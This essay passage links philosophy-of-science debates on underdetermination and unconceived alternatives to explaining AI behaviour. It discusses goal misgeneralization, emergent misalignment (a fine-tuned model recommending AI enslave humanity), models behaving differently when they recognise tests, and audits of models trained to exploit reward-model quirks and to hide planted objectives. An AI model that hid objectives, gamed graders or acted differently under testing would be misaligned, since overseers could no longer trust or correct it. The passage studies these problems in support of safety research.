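Suppose a chess player loses after several blunders. The obvious explanation is that she wanted to win and played badly, but she might also have wanted to make exactly those moves, or wanted nothing at all. By the proof, a preference for short programs can favor the obvious explanation by no more than a fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a preference probably favors the false explanations, because the true one has to describe the player's wants and her weaknesses separately.

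The fixed amount depends on the programming language, and in practice it could be large enough to matter. Laudan would also say, rightly, that nobody reasonable believes the player wanted to blunder. But that judgment relies on knowledge about people, such as that they groan when they notice a mistake and that groaning is a sign of regret. The observer has to assume that groaning is a sign of regret. The groans are already part of π, so no amount of further behavioral data can remove the underdetermination. Looking inside the agent might help, but somebody would still have to decide which internal states count as wanting something.

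### New experiments

Experiments can distinguish between some hypotheses that no amount of passive observation could. Suppose researchers find that poor sleep (X), stress (Y) and headaches (Z) tend to occur together, but that among people with the same level of stress, poor sleep and headaches are unrelated. Poor sleep may cause stress, which causes headaches (X→Y→Z), or stress may cause both poor sleep and headaches (X←Y→Z). The first structure gives each combination of values the probability P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y), and the second gives it P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y). These are equal, because P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) are both the probability of x and y occurring together. Any survey results will therefore fit both structures equally well.

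Waking volunteers during the night would settle whether poor sleep causes stress, which then causes headaches, or whether stress causes both poor sleep and headaches. In the first case, the volunteers will become more stressed and have more headaches. In the second, neither their stress nor their headaches will change. This assumes that the waking affects stress only through sleep, which may not be true of volunteers who resent being woken.

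In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the game and then moved the coin. The agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, cites CoinRun as a famous example of a model doing the right thing for the wrong reason. While the coin stayed at the end, "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward, and they would have continued to do so however many levels of the same design were added.

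Moving the coin during testing showed which explanation of the agent was right. When the researchers also moved it in a small share of the training levels, the new agents were much more likely to go for the coin, so the change also affected which predictor training selected. Højmark and colleagues used conflicting beliefs about graders and developers to show which explanation was right for language models.

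Each such experiment tests only the differences its designers thought to introduce. In a maze game from the same research, agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They mostly followed the color. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports training more than a thousand agents on a simplified version and finding that retraining with a different random seed could change the preference. Moving the target around the maze would not have revealed these preferences, because its color and shape would have moved together.

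### Rivals that differ by arbitrarily little

These experiments worked because the rivals predicted noticeably different results. Pitts (2016), in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*, describes rivals whose predictions can differ by as little as anyone likes. The photon has no mass in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism but has some mass m in Proca's theories, and the smaller m is, the closer their predictions come to Maxwell's. If Maxwell's theory is right, a good enough experiment can rule out any particular value of m above zero, but no experiment can rule out the whole family of Proca theories, because some masses will always be too small for it to detect.

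A single convincing measurement of a photon's mass could still refute Maxwell's massless theory. Something like this happened with neutrinos, whose masses many physicists had assumed to be zero. Norton's suspicion that equivalent theories are really one theory in two forms doesn't apply to these rivals, because they make different predictions. Pitts does find that theory can resolve some cases, since for the related Yang-Mills theories the near-match usually disappears once physicists take quantum mechanics into account.

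Two models that make nearly the same predictions now can make very different ones later. Wolf and Read describe two models of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Their predictions for anything astronomers can measure today come arbitrarily close, but in one the universe eventually collapses and in the other the acceleration merely stops. People who only want good predictions have as much reason to care about this difference as those who want the true theory.

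Testing an AI model for rare failures has the same structure. One hypothesis is that the failure rate is zero, and its rivals are all the higher rates. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses.

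More tests lower the bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. Lowering it to one failure in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. A smaller bound can't settle a physicist's question of whether the photon has any mass at all, but it can often satisfy a developer, because a spam filter that fails once in a million emails is good enough. For a model that could do catastrophic harm in a single failure, the tolerable rate may be so low that nobody could run enough tests. The calculation also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of later use, and a model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it.

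## Unconceived alternatives in science and in explanations of AI behaviour

Tests for rare failures start from a stated hypothesis, but Kyle Stanford worries about hypotheses that nobody has thought to state yet. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford (2001) gave up trying to show that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. He dismissed recipes for constructing rivals, like Kukla's, and thought the few convincing examples couldn't support a conclusion about all of science. Many of the other examples just add a claim that the theory doesn't need. A physicist can drop the claim that the universe is at rest, for example, and still use Newton's physics.

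Even transient underdetermination is a problem, because people have to decide what to believe before further evidence arrives. Lawrence Sklar, who used the term in 1975, advised them to keep the belief they already have. *Sklar on Methodological Conservatism* quotes a passage in which he called it unreasonable to give up a belief merely because an equally well-supported alternative exists.

Stanford drew a more skeptical conclusion because he thought that even if new evidence eliminates one rival, there will probably be another by the time anyone asks whether to believe the surviving theory. Sklar had assumed that scientists have yet to think of vast numbers of respectable hypotheses. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, notes that Stanford criticized Sklar for not arguing for this. Stanford's own argument comes from the history of science.

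### The New Induction

Stanford set out the argument at length in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* and called it the New Induction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often come to believe a theory by eliminating its competitors. This is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible ones.
2. In nearly every field, past scientists failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their own time supported about as well. Later scientists accepted those alternatives.
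3. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of all the alternatives.
4. So today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived alternatives too, and people should use those theories without believing them.

The pessimistic induction is an older argument that present theories are probably false because most past ones turned out to be. A physicist can answer that current theories predict far better than the old ones did, but that answer doesn't work against Stanford, because his induction is about the people who think up theories.

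His main evidence comes from nineteenth-century biology. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. According to his theory, pangenesis, gemmules circulate, multiply and collect in the reproductive cells, then direct growth in the offspring. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, list what the theory could explain: children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules, some animals can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and a grandparent's trait can reappear because gemmules can lie dormant for generations.

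Darwin assumed that a parent's features cause the child's. He thought that if a mother and daughter both have red hair, the cells that made the mother's hair must have sent something to the daughter. But the same inherited material might have caused the red hair in both, without the mother's hair affecting the daughter's. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind, and it fits the resemblances Darwin knew about just as well. Darwin didn't recognize this kind of theory as a serious competitor, even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed a version of it.

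Galton and August Weismann, who came next, also missed alternatives. Galton didn't consider that other hereditary units might influence whether a given unit takes effect. Weismann thought the hereditary material must break up as an embryo develops, with different parts going to different cells. He didn't conceive of a process that would leave a complete copy in every specialized cell.

Novick and Scholl agree that Darwin privately believed pangenesis, but point out that most other biologists didn't. George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis explained the facts better than earlier attempts, but objected that "all its elements are inferences". Nobody had independent evidence that gemmules existed or could multiply. Breeding experiments and work on chromosomes provided such evidence for genes early in the twentieth century, and biochemists later showed that nucleic acids carry inherited traits.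 If biologists generally demand such evidence, fewer of their beliefs depend on having thought of every alternative.

### Have scientists become better at searching?

Philip Kitcher's response to talk of possible rivals was "give us a rival explanation", and he would then consider whether it was serious. That is a reasonable request when someone offers only a bare possibility, and Stanford agrees that this isn't enough. But Stanford claims to have evidence that rivals exist. Similarly, an editor who has found misprints in every previous book from a printer has reason to expect some in the next one before finding any.

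Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected that Stanford's evidence concerns individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed alternatives that other biologists found within a few decades, and today's scientific communities are far larger and better connected. Stanford replied that communities would have to come close to exhausting the alternatives for the objection to succeed, and that modern science is in some ways worse at finding radical ones. A Victorian gentleman could pursue any idea he liked, whereas a modern researcher must first persuade a panel of established colleagues to fund it. Researchers under 40 received over half of the competitive research awards from the US National Institutes of Health in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. These figures show who gets funding, but they don't establish that scientists now think of fewer new theories.

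Michael Devitt objects that new technology has steadily improved scientists' methods for learning about what they can't observe (quoted in Muntean 2022, *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*). Stanford accepts that today's scientific communities are better than earlier ones at testing theories, but not that they are better at inventing new ones.

Ruhmkorff argues that even if scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, it doesn't follow that there are usually alternatives to notice, just as being bad at spotting tigers doesn't mean there are usually tigers around. Stanford's cases can't show how often alternatives exist, because he looked at theories that scientists later replaced, and each of those was bound to have had a better alternative. Theories with no serious alternative left would count as evidence on the other side, but nobody can identify them with certainty.

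Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, works out when a failed search is good evidence that there is nothing to find. Let a be the probability, before the search, that no serious rival exists, and let d be the probability that scientists would have found one if it did. After they search and find nothing, the probability that no rival exists is

1 / (1 + (1 − d)(1/a − 1)).

If a is 20%, the result is 33% when d is 50% and 71% when d is 90%. Dellsén argues that d is higher for theories that large communities have accepted for a long time. Asking how high d is for a particular theory seems better than asking whether science in general has improved, but historians can only guess at d.

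Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants nearly everything Stanford says about unconceived alternatives but denies that it matters much, because a future theory may replace the present one and still keep parts of it. Stanford calls this a Pyrrhic victory if few parts survive, and says nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Chakravartty suggests that detailed causal knowledge can identify them. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge and could manipulate charged things systematically. This seems a good answer for properties that people can manipulate, but a weaker one for the rest of a theory.

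### Functions nobody has thought of

Developers fix the set of candidate predictors before training begins. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can compute at most 2^16,000,000 different functions. Nobody has thought about more than a tiny fraction of them individually, so in a loose sense nearly all are unconceived. But Stanford's problem is that scientists can't select a theory they haven't thought of, whereas a training algorithm routinely returns functions that no person has imagined.

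The problem comes back if the right function isn't in the set. Suppose the true function is y = x², and an analyst who considers only straight lines fits one to data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. With enough data, the best line is y = x − 1/6. It is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range, but at x = 3 it gives about 2.8, while the true value is 9. More data from the same range would make the analyst surer of the same line. Bas van Fraassen described the corresponding risk in science as choosing "the best of a bad lot."

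Large networks can represent so many functions that what is missing is more often an input than a function. If a hospital's records leave out patients' medication, a network trained on them can't use that information, however large it is. Stanford's problem does carry over to the people who decide what data to record, because they may not think of a variable that matters.

Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* proposes using machine learning to search for what scientists have missed. It suggests adversarial methods, in which one network typically generates artificial data and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The generator could produce phenomena that fit the available evidence but that people wouldn't have imagined because of their habits of thought. Scientists would then look for theories that allow for these phenomena.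 The proposal deals only with rival theories that future evidence could distinguish. It doesn't address empirically equivalent theories or the question of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction.

A generator could well help, since its blind spots should differ from a physicist's. But it still has blind spots, and Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that its results depend on the architecture and settings someone chooses. The evidence it was trained on also can't show which of its novel samples are physically possible. Current language models make the idea easier to apply because they can propose whole hypotheses in words, but models trained on the same human writing may share many human habits of thought.

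### A result that researchers didn't expect

Much like Darwin, investigators who want to explain a model's behavior list the explanations they can think of, eliminate some by experiment and tend to believe what is left. A result from 2025 suggests that their lists can be seriously incomplete.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

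Control experiments ruled out the obvious explanations. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect, so further training on code wasn't enough. Insecure code wasn't enough either, because the effect disappeared when the users in the examples said they needed it for a security class. The model also wasn't simply more willing to obey harmful requests, since it refused them much more often than a model trained to comply. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, which ruled out explanations specific to code.

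Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence than surprise expressed afterwards, when people may misremember what they expected.

Two explanations have since gained support. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found an internal pattern that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why training doesn't teach a model only to give bad advice on one subject. They found that a model can learn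 this narrow behavior, but that the general behavior fits the training examples more efficiently and is more stable. The two explanations are compatible because the first describes what changed inside the model and the second describes why training changed it. Chakravartty's criterion supports believing in the internal pattern because researchers can manipulate it, even if a later theory describes it differently.

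It's less clear that the explanation was unconceived in Stanford's sense. In 2022, janus's essay *Simulators* had already described language models as simulating characters. Researchers could have reasoned from this that a model trained to sabotage its users' code might come to play a villain, but few seem to have predicted it. Frost-Arnold's *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* points out that Stanford's argument can't use cases where someone had already conceived the successor theory, and emergent misalignment may be such a case. For a developer the practical result is much the same, because nobody runs the test if nobody applies the idea.

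One example also can't show how often investigators miss the right explanation. Surprising results attract more attention than expected ones, so a list of famous surprises would have the same bias that Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's cases.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can measure the miss rate directly if they train a model to have a particular objective and ask people who don't know the objective to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 strange preferences of reward models, the automated graders used in training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these supposed preferences. The model also exploited some that this further training had left out, apparently because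 it had learned a general objective of doing whatever the graders rate highly.

Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and the comparison between kinds of access depends on a single team's failure.

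AI investigators allow many more trials. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same problem to an agent built on a language model, and it found the objective in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Godfrey-Smith would expect a community to do better than its members, but how much better depends on whether they miss things for the same reasons. If ten investigators each have a 13% chance of success and fail independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but if they always fail together, the chance stays at 13%.

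These rates are estimates of Dellsén's d, whose value the history of science can only suggest. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has no hidden objective, and an audit finds none. If the audit would have caught a hidden objective 13% of the time, the developer should now be about 53% confident that there isn't one. That confidence should be 63% if the detection rate is 42%, and 80% if it is 75%.

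*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secretly favoring a particular country. The models don't disclose the behavior when asked. An AI investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against disclosing it made auditing harder. Developers therefore have no single miss rate to apply to a new model.

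Somebody also had to think of every planted behavior. The audits are still relevant to Stanford's argument, since investigators can fail to conceive of an alternative that someone else knows, just as Darwin missed alternatives that later biologists know. But the people who plant objectives and the people who look for them usually belong to the same field and have read the same papers, and the people looking know that there is something to find. Both facts probably make the measured miss rate lower than it would be for objectives that arise by themselves, although a planted objective may be harder to find if its designers took special care to hide it.

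The audits can't be used to estimate Dellsén's a, the probability that there was nothing to find. To return to Ruhmkorff's comparison, releasing tigers shows how good people are at spotting them, but not how many live in the forest. Researchers could get closer to the natural case by training models on narrow tasks whose side effects nobody knows, recording investigators' predictions and then testing the models widely. Betley and colleagues' survey was a small step in this direction. Even then, the tests would reveal only the side effects somebody thought to test for.
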